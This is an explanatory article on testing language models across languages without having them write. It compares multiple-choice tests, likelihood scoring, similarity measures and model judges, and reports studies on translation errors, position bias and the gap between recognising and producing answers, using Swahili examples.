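# Can a language model's multilingual ability be checked without having it write? Multiple-choice tests, similarity scores and model judges

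## What are the ways of testing a language model in many languages?

Multilingual evaluation measures how well a language model works in several languages. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on very large amounts of text, so its ability in a language depends partly on how much of the training text is in that language.

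The amount of training text varies greatly between languages. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) puts the English share of the archive at about 42.6% and the Swahili share at 0.01%, although more than 100 million people speak Swahili. English can make up an even larger share of training sets. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) note that about 90% of the documents used to train Llama 2, an open model from Meta, were in English. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda had other open models produce 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt and counted the passages in each language. English again had a much larger share than it has on the web. Text in small languages is scarce and often comes from few sources. *FineWeb2* (2025)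 describes a training set covering 1,868 pairs of language and script, in which many of the smaller languages have almost nothing except Bible and Wikipedia text.

Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted about 2,500 languages into six resource classes that researchers still use. They estimated the amount of raw text from the number of Wikipedia pages, and the amount of labelled data (text to which people have added answers or categories) from entries in two catalogues of language data.

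| Class | Name | Data available | Examples | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some raw text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 |
| 3 | Rising Stars | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 |
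| 4 | Underdogs | raw text comparable to class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese | 18 |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 |

Swahili is in class 2. Researchers disagree about whether it is a low-resource language, meaning one with little text or labelled data for training and testing. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found that researchers who classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, with a cut-off at 0.1%, call Swahili low-resource. Others place it in the middle because it has many speakers and more ready-made datasets than a language such as Hausa.

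### Four kinds of test

*Uhura* (2024), a set of test questions in six African languages, includes the Swahili question "Ni nini hutokea ikiwa unapeperusha bendera ya Marekani usiku?" ("What happens if you fly the US flag at night?"). The four options are that you break the law, that you dishonour the flag, that nothing happens, and that you have bad luck. The correct answer, according to the answer key, is that nothing happens.

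In this form the item belongs to a **multiple-choice test**. The model may name a letter, which a short program finds in its reply. Alternatively, the model writes nothing, and the program takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Either way, the scorer has to know that the correct answer is C but doesn't have to know Swahili. Random guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's o1-preview chose "you dishonour the flag" on the Swahili version, while GPT-4, an older and generally weaker model, got the English version right. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) uses the same format to test reading, with the same 900 four-option questions about short passages in each of 122 language variants.

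A **similarity score** is a number for how close two texts are, and testers can apply it at two different points. The first is inside the model. To predict the next token, a model turns a text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and testers use the angle between two vectors to measure how alike the texts are (cosine similarity). *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) feeds a model the same 100 or so sentences in English and in another language. For the flag question, it would check whether the Swahili sentence lies closer to its own English translation than to any other English sentence in the set, and whether the same holds in the other direction. The model's score is the share of sentences that pass. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) point out in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* that the average similarity between any two texts in a model can be quite high,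 so the comparison with mismatched sentences is necessary. The scorer needs to know only which sentences are translations of each other.

The other point is the model's written output, which a formula compares with a reference text. Suppose the model answers the flag question in its own words, and the reference is the correct option, "Hakuna kinachotokea ikiwa unapeperusha bendera usiku". A common formula, F1, combines the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. The reply "Hakuna kinachotokea" ("nothing happens") is correct but scores only 0.5, because it contains just two of the reference's six words. The reply "Unavunja sheria ikiwa unapeperusha bendera usiku" ("you break the law if you fly the flag at night") is wrong but scores 0.67, because it shares four words with the reference. Computing F1 requires no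 knowledge of Swahili, but here it gives the wrong answer a higher score than the correct one.

Testing a model "without generation" can mean two things. In the strict sense, the model writes nothing. For example, a program reads the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, or compares its internal vectors. In the loose sense, the model writes something, such as the letter of an answer option or even a whole translation, but nobody reads it as a piece of writing.

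**Closed generation** asks for an output that a scorer can check against a known answer. The flag question would have to become something like "How many stars does the flag have?", and the scorer would look for "50". The best-known multilingual example is MGSM, a set of school maths problems translated from English. Takase and Honda ran several open models on it. Gemma-3-27B solved 96.0% of the problems in English and 84.4% in Swahili, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 87.2% and 56.8%. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) also counts translation and summarising as closed tasks, since each has a reference and a fairly settled way of scoring, usually a similarity formula. The boundary between the two kinds of test is not sharp.

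Answers in words are harder to check than numbers. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, wrote short-answer questions about Kiswahili (Swahili). During development they noticed that many models kept giving a valid synonym that was missing from the answer list. A native speaker reviewed the questions, and most of the reviewer's edits added such answers. Someone who knows the language still has to do this work, but only once, before any model takes the test.

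**Open-ended generation** has no single correct output. A tester might ask the model to explain to a Swahili-speaking visitor how Americans treat their flag after dark. One good reply might mention that the flag should be lit, while another might begin by explaining why people care. The scorer must decide whether the reply is accurate and whether the Swahili is good, which takes a fluent reader for each language. That reader may be a person or a model judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. A judge receives the instruction and the reply, sometimes with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a score, a label or a ranking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use such judges outside English, treats human experts as the upper bound on quality and judges as the cheaper, faster substitute.

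A model judge can be less accurate in the language where it is needed more. Zhang and colleagues tested their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on English social media posts and on Swahili machine translations of them. Its accuracy at telling whether a post described a source of stress was 90.3% in English and 82.3% in Swahili, though poor translation may account for part of the difference.

### What "multilingual" can mean

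A developer who says that a model supports Swahili could mean any of several things. The model may understand Swahili text. It may answer factual questions or reason through problems posed in Swahili. It may reply in Swahili when addressed in Swahili, which is a separate ability that matters because a correct answer in English is of little use to someone who can't read English. It may write Swahili that native speakers find natural. And the content of its answers may suit the places where people speak Swahili.

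In practice, a model can be strong in one of these abilities and weaker in another. Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese versions of general maths and knowledge tests and on questions about Japan. Scores on the general tests rose with the total computation used in training, whatever the language, while scores on the questions about Japan rose with the computation used on Japanese text. Both relationships are loose, and the models are modest in size, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Still, some differences between individual models are large. Sarashina2.2-3B, a small model trained on a lot of Japanese text, scored 52.0 on one set of questions about Japan, against 26.8 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is about ten times its size. The larger model scored higher on maths in Japanese, 76.0 to 60.4.

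Knowing about a language is also different from using it. Lelièvre and colleagues pose all their questions in English. One asks how many consonant sounds the letters *d* and *h* stand for in the word *fedha* (the answer is one). The best models score above 90% on the Kiswahili set, which a model could do without writing a Kiswahili sentence. The researchers say that they test the form of the language and not its use, and that they are building separate tests of use.

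Naturalness and local fit are the easiest to overlook, because a text can lack both and still be understood. Native speakers who reviewed Zhang and colleagues' machine-translated prompts found English phrasing throughout, such as a literal translation of "mixed-race" instead of the Swahili word *chotara*. *Uhura*'s own translators singled out the flag question as a poor local fit because it relies on American etiquette that may have no counterpart in African cultures. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) describes a partial remedy for maths problems, in which native annotators supply local names, so a Swahili problem may mention Dar es Salaam.

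### Validity, reliability and standardisation

A test is valid if it measures what its makers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon being tested, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the score. For a maths test, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is a set of word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. A high score on such a test in Swahili gives some support to the claim that the model "reasons well in Swahili", but much less to the claim that it "speaks Swahili". Of the 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

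A test is reliable if repeating it, or giving an equivalent version, produces about the same score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. *Uhura* tested five wordings of the instructions for its science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Swahili score hardly changed, but o1-mini's score in Northern Sotho had a standard deviation of about 16.5 points, so any single result for that model means very little. A reliable test can still be invalid. For example, a model could miss the flag question every time because it doesn't know American customs.

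Standardisation means giving every test-taker the same items under the same conditions and scoring them by the same rule. Across languages, this requires parallel items, which are the same questions in each language, so that only the language differs. Even closed tests are often not standardised. Kreutzer and colleagues found that developers use different formulas to score one popular translation test and show models different numbers of worked examples before the MGSM problems.

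### Two ways of measuring agreement

To find out whether a test can stand in for human readers, researchers compare its results with people's judgments. One of the two measures they mostly use is rank correlation, which shows how closely two methods agree on the order of things. Suppose people rank four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a test ranks them A, C, B, D. Four models make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one (B and C). Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, is then (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Takase and Honda used tau to check their method of estimating training languages against the published figures for Llama 2, and got 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model.

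Rank correlation captures only the order of the models. Lelièvre and colleagues cut their Kiswahili pool from 307 questions to 150, and more than half of the discarded questions were ones that all ten trial models had answered correctly. The ten models stayed in the same order, so the rank correlation (tau) was 1.00, but their percentages could still have changed a lot.

Kappa measures how much two raters agree, corrected for chance. Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 answers as correct and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. If they had assigned their 90 "correct" marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

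Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all answers are right. Lelièvre and colleagues had three model judges check short answers. In English, pairs of judges agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of answers, with kappas from 0.773 to 0.897. In Kiswahili, they agreed on 97.5% to 98.7%, with kappas from 0.944 to 0.970. The judges were matching a word or two against a list under strict instructions, which makes the high agreement in Kiswahili less surprising. It is weak evidence that they could grade a Kiswahili essay, and it doesn't show that they would agree with people.

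### The difficulty with writing

The easiest tests to standardise are those in which the model writes least. When a question is translated from English to Swahili, its answer key still applies, and the person running the test doesn't need to read Swahili. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, model judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Yet most multilingual benchmarks do not test writing, which makes up 30% to 45% of what people ask of chatbots in the six widely used languages examined by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. Scoring a model's Swahili prose requires a reader who is good at Swahili. Fluent human raters are slow, expensive and, for many languages, hard to find, while a model judge was usually trained on the same limited supply of Swahili text as the model it is grading.

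## Why are multiple-choice tests easier to standardise across languages?

Once people who know the language have helped prepare a multiple-choice test, anyone can use the same answer key to mark any number of models. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues chose the format for *The Belebele Benchmark* because they expected it to give "the fairest evaluation across languages". One alternative, having the model copy the answer from the passage, works less well in languages that change the endings of words. In Finnish, for example, "in Helsinki" is the single word *Helsingissä*, so a program looking for *Helsinki* could mark it wrong.

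The chance level, 25% with four options, is also the same in every language, so testers can rescale scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1. A score of 60% then becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.47. A model judge's scores have no such fixed point, since the judge might give most texts a 6 out of 10. The 25% figure assumes that the wording doesn't give the answer away. To check this, Bandarkar and colleagues trained a crude model based only on which words occurred, and it got 28% of the English questions right.

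Marking costs almost nothing, so the tests can be large. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) has the same roughly 14,000 exam questions in 42 languages. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 exam questions for *INCLUDE* and paid a little over half a cent per question, or more than $1,000 in all, to run GPT-4o on them. Tests of writing are usually much smaller, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that most public multilingual ones have fewer than 500 prompts per language. For a model that gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points with 500 questions and 0.8 points with 14,000.

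The fixed answer key of a multiple-choice test also avoids two known problems with model judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* identifies two papers from 2025 that deliberately used objective scoring instead of a judge. Dussolle and colleagues were concerned that judges favour their own output, and Song and colleagues that judges are unreliable in low-resource languages. Other closed tests avoid these problems too, because they don't need a judge either.

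Giving answer options saves work in marking. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) wanted open questions because they considered multiple choice "not representative of real-world generative scenarios". They kept only the Global-MMLU questions that still made sense without options, which left 4,215 per language. They needed GPT-4.1 models to mark the answers and two native speakers per language to check a sample of the marking. The judge agreed with the speakers on only 90.3% of the sample, even though the answers were just a few words long.

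### How a program picks the answer

In the **letter method**, the prompt contains the question and the options, labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". If the tester can read the model's probabilities, a program compares the four letters as possible next tokens and picks the most probable one. Otherwise, the model writes a reply and the program searches it for a letter. Translating the test doesn't change the length of the answers being compared, because they are still single letters.

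The model has to be able to follow the format, and small models often can't. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared ways of running the same tests on 26 models with 2 billion parameters. They checked whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. On these criteria, the letter method won only 20% of its comparisons with other formats, and 38% with three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study covered only Norwegian and Finnish.

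In the **likelihood method**, the model sees the question without the options. For each option, the program calculates how probable it is that the model would continue with exactly that text. This is the probability of the option's first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on. The products are tiny, so programs add logarithms instead. For a question x and an option with tokens a₁ to aₙ, the score is:

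log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so every extra token lowers an option's total log-probability, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Many testers therefore use **length normalisation**, which divides the total by the option's length.

Suppose option A has 2 tokens and a total log-probability of −4.0, while option B has 6 tokens and a total of −7.2. A has the higher total, and the model assigns it about 25 times the probability of B. But B has the higher mean per token, at −1.2 compared with −2.0 for A, so averaging changes the selected answer from A to B.

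Now suppose someone translates the question. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often split words into more pieces in languages that are rare in their training text. If the translated option A has 8 tokens and a total of −8.0, and B happens to stay the same, both methods change their answer:

| Version | Option A: tokens, total, mean | Option B: tokens, total, mean | Raw sum picks | Mean picks |
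|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2, −4.0, −2.0 | 6, −7.2, −1.2 | A | B |
| Translation | 8, −8.0, −1.0 | 6, −7.2, −1.2 | B | A |

The options mean the same thing in both language versions. If the model gets the question right in one language and wrong in the other, a tester could easily take this for a difference in knowledge.

Neither method is simply correct. As *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out, the raw sum reflects the probabilities the model actually assigns to the options, while the mean is a rule of thumb. The mean can also over-correct. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verbs that the tokenizer split in two with plural verbs that it left whole. After the early stages of training, the split verb always had the higher mean, whichever form was grammatical. This is probably because the second half of a word is easy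 to predict from the first, which raises the average.

Other kinds of normalisation depend less on the tokenizer. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, uses a common testing program, lm-evaluation-harness, which can report accuracy both from the raw sum and after dividing by the number of bytes (units of computer storage). *TokEval* (2026) also divides by bytes, in a related measure, to compare models with different tokenizers. Dividing by bytes favours some scripts, because in the usual encoding a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Hindi character three. The difference mostly cancels out within a question, but not if one option is a number or an English name and the others are in Hindi. Another method subtracts the log-probability the option has without the question, so that an option gains no advantage from being a common phrase.

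### Translated questions and local exams

Belebele, Global-MMLU and INCLUDE all use four options, but their makers got the questions in different ways.

| Test | Source of the questions | Languages | Questions per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | written in English, translated by people | 122 variants | 900 |
| Global-MMLU | English exam questions, translated by people and machines | 42 | about 14,000 |
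| INCLUDE | local exams in the original language | 44 | up to 550 in the main subset |

For Belebele, Bandarkar and colleagues started from passages that professionals had already translated into about 200 languages for a translation test. Annotators wrote questions about the English passages, and translators then translated each question to match the wording of the existing passage translation. A second person proofread every translation. The language versions are as close to parallel as such a test is likely to get, so a model's scores in Khmer and Portuguese refer to the same 900 questions. However, all the texts were originally in English, and Bandarkar and colleagues warn that "translationese", the slightly foreign style of translated text, may make scores in other languages not directly comparable with English ones. They also measured human performance only in English (97.6%), so the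 test has no human score for Khmer.

Global-MMLU is a translation of MMLU, a widely used English test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Singh and colleagues ran all of it through Google Translate, then replaced or corrected as much as they could. Fourteen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, have professional translations or corrections. In another 11, volunteers corrected some of the questions, at least 50 per language. The remaining 16 have only the machine translation. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the translations they checked. Every language therefore has the same questions, but the translation quality varies, and the weakest translations are often in languages with little data, such as Hausa and Somali.

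INCLUDE avoids translation. Romanou and colleagues collected 1,926 school, university, professional and driving exams from 52 countries, and native speakers checked many of the extracted questions. To standardise the main subset, they dropped questions with fewer than four options and removed extra options from the rest. People in each country have to answer these questions, which cover their own laws and history. In nearly every language with suitable exams, GPT-4o did better on world history than on the history of the region. Translated American questions would be unlikely to reveal this weakness.

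The exams in INCLUDE differ in difficulty and subject across languages. If a model scores 80% in Italian and 60% in Greek, it may be worse at Greek, or the Greek exams may be harder. INCLUDE can therefore show which of two models does better in Greek, but not whether one model is better in Greek or in Italian. Parallel items are designed for that second comparison.

### Where the conditions still differ

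Two testers can use the same questions and answer key but score the models differently. Singh and colleagues scored open models by likelihood, but the companies behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't give users the necessary probabilities, so those models had to write their answers. This is one reason the researchers advise against comparing the two groups directly. Readers can't tell whether such a comparison is fair if scores are published without the scoring method.

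The choice of set-up can largely reverse a ranking of models. Qian and colleagues used two set-ups to rank six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. One used likelihood scoring without normalisation and counted correct answers. The other used answer letters, measured the probability of the correct letter, and combined the results differently. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6, and the best model in one was the worst in the other. These were small models at an early stage of training, so the rankings of strong models would probably change less.

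The length allowed for a reply also affects the score. When Romanou and colleagues let GPT-4o write 512 tokens instead of 50, its average on INCLUDE rose by 3.1 points, and its Uzbek score rose by 17.2. With the shorter limit, the model had been explaining the question and running out of space before it named a letter. Replies in the wrong format can also push a score below the 25% expected by chance, so chance is a true floor only when the program reads the answer from the model's probabilities.

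**Option order** can also affect scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran each MMLU question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. A model that responds only to the content should score the same each time. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst positions when prompted to think step by step.

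| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |

With 1,425 questions per non-English language, gaps of two or three points could be chance, but gaps of 20.8 and 29.5 points could not. Testing only in English would have missed both. Ordinary tests spread the correct answers evenly over the letters, which averages out part of the effect, but a model that favours one letter in Chinese will still lose points there for reasons unrelated to its Chinese. Li and colleagues found almost no such bias in DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned at length before answering, though this makes the test more expensive to run and has the model write a good deal.

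**Translation errors** undermine the comparison between languages most directly. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited EU20, a set of five English tests that an earlier project had machine-translated into 20 European languages. The answer keys were all intact, but in HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a short text, 327 of the 10,042 questions had empty options in at least one language. Three model annotators, deciding by majority, found no error in 72.6% of the translated items in ARC, a science test, but in only 19.3% of those in HellaSwag.

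These percentages are rough. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found that the three models from the audit often marked errors in different places than professional translators did. The order of the tests is more trustworthy, because a separate quality measure also put ARC first and HellaSwag last.

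The follow-up also estimated that accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with a translation error, after allowing for faults in the English and for whether the model could solve the English version. In one French item from MMLU, the option "Wrong", meaning immoral, had become "Faux", meaning untrue. Removing the estimated effect of the errors left the ranking of the models mostly unchanged. A badly translated test may therefore still show which model is better in French, but exaggerate how much worse they all are in French than in English.

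Some translation errors make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that when a translator handles the question and the options separately, grammatical gender can reveal the answer. If a Spanish question ends in *una* and only one option is a feminine noun, the reader can choose it without knowing the subject. Human translation doesn't prevent every error either. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found mistakes in the human-translated maths problems of MGSM, including a "Tuesday" that had become "Thursday".

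Even a perfectly translated question can test knowledge specific to another part of the world. Singh and colleagues had people review 2,850 MMLU questions, and 28% needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depended on geography, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Rankings of 14 models changed more on these **culture-bound questions** than on the others, with an average of 5.7 rank changes per language compared with 3.4. Part of that difference may come from the smaller number of culture-bound questions and from their mix of subjects, since more than half are in the humanities.

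Finally, models may have seen the questions before. Bandarkar and colleagues published Belebele openly, knowing that its questions might end up in training data. One model they tested, BLOOMZ, had been trained on the translation set the passages came from, so they left it out of their analysis. They had no way to check this for GPT-3.5. Leaked questions can also distort comparisons between languages, because a popular test is more likely to be in a model's training data in English than in Khmer.

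Testers can standardise some of these conditions by publishing the prompt and scoring method and by rotating the options. This makes the score repeatable, but it may still measure the wrong thing. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a reasoning test in which a faulty translation made the expected answer impossible to reach in Bengali and Chinese, and accuracy was 0% in both languages. A Chinese reviewer checked one defective item and found that the model had correctly solved the problem as written in Chinese.

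## Does choosing the right answer show that a model can write the language?

A model has to understand the questions to pass a Swahili multiple-choice test, and it usually has to know some facts. Answering the same questions in a paragraph is a different task because the model also has to find the right Swahili words and fit them together.

Many people can read a newspaper in a foreign language but couldn't write a decent letter in it. Models may be different, because training them to predict Swahili text also gives them practice in producing it. If reading and writing improve together, a multiple-choice score could stand in for a writing test. Researchers have looked for this link by comparing scores across models and by asking the same questions with and without answer options.

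### What the scores rise and fall with

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) argues that the usual multilingual tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. The researchers used three open models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in a thinking variant, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a non-thinking variant, which answers directly. They chose models of similar ability because a large model usually beats a small one at everything, which alone would make any two tests seem to agree.

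They compared the test scores of these six entries with ratings from LMArena, a website where people enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models. They measured agreement with Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau. They also compared each multilingual test with an English test of the same skill.

| Test | What the model does | Correlation with user ratings | Correlation with an English test |
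|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE | answers questions from local exams | −0.26 | 0.83 (MMLU-Pro, general knowledge) |
| MT-AIME24 | solves translated competition maths problems | −0.09 | 0.94 (AIME25, competition maths) |
| Round-trip translation | translates an English text into another language and back | 0.94 | not reported |

Whether a model reasons at length before answering explains much of this pattern. In all three model families, the thinking variant scored far higher than the non-thinking variant on the existing tests, including by more than 20 percentage points on MT-AIME24, but users rated it about the same or lower. Long reasoning helps with exam questions and maths problems, but it apparently did little to improve the replies that users voted on.

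The mistakes fit the same explanation. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted all the errors of Qwen3-235B's thinking variant by hand, in 11 languages. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of its errors in Bengali and Chinese were wrong facts, and only a few came from misreading the question or the options. On MT-AIME24, every error in French, Russian and Thai was a failure of reasoning. When they repeated the exercise with four other models, wrong facts made up 81% to 98% of the INCLUDE errors, depending on the model and language, and misunderstandings rarely exceeded 10%. Misunderstandings were more common on the maths problems but rarely exceeded 25%.

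A model can read a Korean question, reason in English and reply with a letter. On INCLUDE, Qwen3-32B answered in the language of the question but reasoned in English 89% to 100% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 91% to 99% of the time. On the maths problems, Qwen3-32B answered Swahili prompts in Swahili only about half the time. Since a program checks only whether the final number is correct, an answer in the wrong language can still get full marks.

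One of the exceptions weakens the researchers' argument. They conclude that the factual and logical errors "occur in English, not even in the target language". But the model whose errors they analysed most closely, Qwen3-235B's thinking variant, reasoned entirely in the language of the question when tested on INCLUDE, so its factual errors there occurred in Bengali, Chinese and other languages. Those errors may still reflect gaps in knowledge, but the language of the reasoning can't be used as evidence of that.

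### How much six entries can show

A correlation of 0.94 sounds almost perfect, but with so few entries it takes little to reach it. Spearman's rho is calculated from d, the difference between an entry's two ranks, and n, the number of entries:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If two rankings of six entries differ only in that two neighbours have swapped, d is 1 for each of those two and 0 for the rest. Then Σd² is 2, and rho is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Six entries have 720 possible orders, and only six of these match a given ranking at least this well (the identical order and the five neighbour swaps). The probability that a random order would do so is 6/720, or 0.008, which is the p-value in the paper. The agreement between round-trip translation and user ratings is therefore unlikely to be luck, although one more swap could have lowered it noticeably.

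The figures for the existing tests are much less certain. By a standard approximation, a correlation of −0.26 among six entries is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to 0.7. Even this range is too narrow, because the entries are three pairs of closely related models, not six independent ones. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present the correlations as a contrast in direction, to be read with the error analysis and the comparison of thinking and non-thinking variants.

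User ratings are also an imperfect measure of language ability. Voters judge the whole reply, so they may prefer an accurate or well-organised reply to one that is better written. The weak correlation may not be specific to languages other than English. If people who ask everyday questions in English don't prefer models with higher exam scores either, an English knowledge test would correlate just as weakly with English votes, and nobody would take that as evidence about the models' English.

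The round-trip comparison covers seven languages: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. All are in the top two of Joshi and colleagues' six resource classes. Strong models probably understand nearly every exam question in these languages, so differences between the models' scores must come from something else, such as knowledge.

Multiple-choice scores do depend on the language when a model has trouble understanding it. In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AfriMMLU, a general-knowledge test with English and African-language versions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 73.8% in English but averaged 36.1% in the African languages, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 94.0% to 83.5%. The smaller model evidently had the knowledge to answer many of the questions it got wrong in the African languages, so a test like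 this doesn't measure knowledge alone.

These objections are weakest against the comparison within pairs. When the same three models reasoned before answering, their test scores rose by many points, but users did not like them any better. A developer who reports a higher INCLUDE score for a new model may therefore have improved its reasoning or knowledge but not its writing.

### The same questions without the options

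Removing the options from a multiple-choice question is a more direct test of whether a model that can choose the right answer can also write it, because the model and the question stay the same. Three groups of researchers did this in 2026.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots that could search the web. They had a model write five-option questions from the day's BBC reporting in six languages. One English question asked which city had hosted a round of peace talks, and a Turkish one asked on what date a district of Ankara had separated from its neighbour. For one day, 6 April 2026, they asked the questions both with and without the options, which gave 850 pairs of answers.

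The questions in *Afri-MCQA* are about images of local life in 12 African countries. Native speakers wrote roughly 500 questions for each of 15 languages, with English versions. In the open-ended form, the model has to answer with a word or short phrase.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how compression affects a model, but it also reports results for the uncompressed model, Qwen3-8B. Wen, Sun and colleagues used 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a reading test in which the model sees a passage and answers "in a few words".

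| Study | Languages | Grader of the free answers | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, six chatbots | English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish | three model judges | 86.9% | 83.6% | 70.2–71.1% |
| Tonja and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 African languages | GPT-4o mini | 76.3% | 68.4% | 38.4% |
| Wen and colleagues, intact Qwen3-8B | nine, including English, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili | a program that looks for the expected words | 90.0% | 86.7% | 46.9% |

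Correcting for guessing, which sets the chance level to 0, removes only 3 to 8 points in each case, so guessing does not explain the rest of the difference.

Strict grading accounts for some of it. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the compressed model was asked when the Azores were discovered and wrote "the 15th century". The expected answer was "Around 1427", so the researchers counted this as an error, although it is true and only less precise. Easy wrong options also account for some of it. They were the answers to other questions, so the correct option would often be the only one that appeared in the passage. When the researchers chose wrong options spelled more like the right one, the intact model's score fell from 90.0% to 85.0%.

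The other two studies used model judges, which can accept a paraphrase. Suzgun and colleagues did not have people check the grading. Their three judges agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.915, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Suzgun and colleagues also counted "I could not find" as an incorrect answer, so some of the loss comes from chatbots declining to guess. For *Afri-MCQA*, bilingual native speakers rated 50 answers per language in eight languages, for the best model of each family, and their ratings showed the same broad pattern as the judge's.

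Much of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores probably arises because recalling a fact is harder than recognising it. The best evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on *Afri-MCQA* fell about as much in English as in African languages. It dropped from 78.7% on multiple-choice questions to 37.8% on open-ended ones in English, and from 76.3% to 38.4% in African languages. Gemini can write English, so the English drop must have another cause. It may recognise the name of a Kikuyu dish among four options but be unable to recall it from a photograph in any language. The similar drop in African languages is therefore weak evidence that Gemini can't write them.

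The pattern was different in a weaker model, Gemma 3 12B, which scored 58.8% in English and 43.4% in the African languages with the options, and 19.1% and 7.1% without them. Corrected for guessing, its African-language score was about 54% of its English score when it could choose an answer, but only 37% when it had to produce one. This wider relative gap could mean that the model understands more of these languages than it can produce, or that GPT-4o mini graded less accurately in them.

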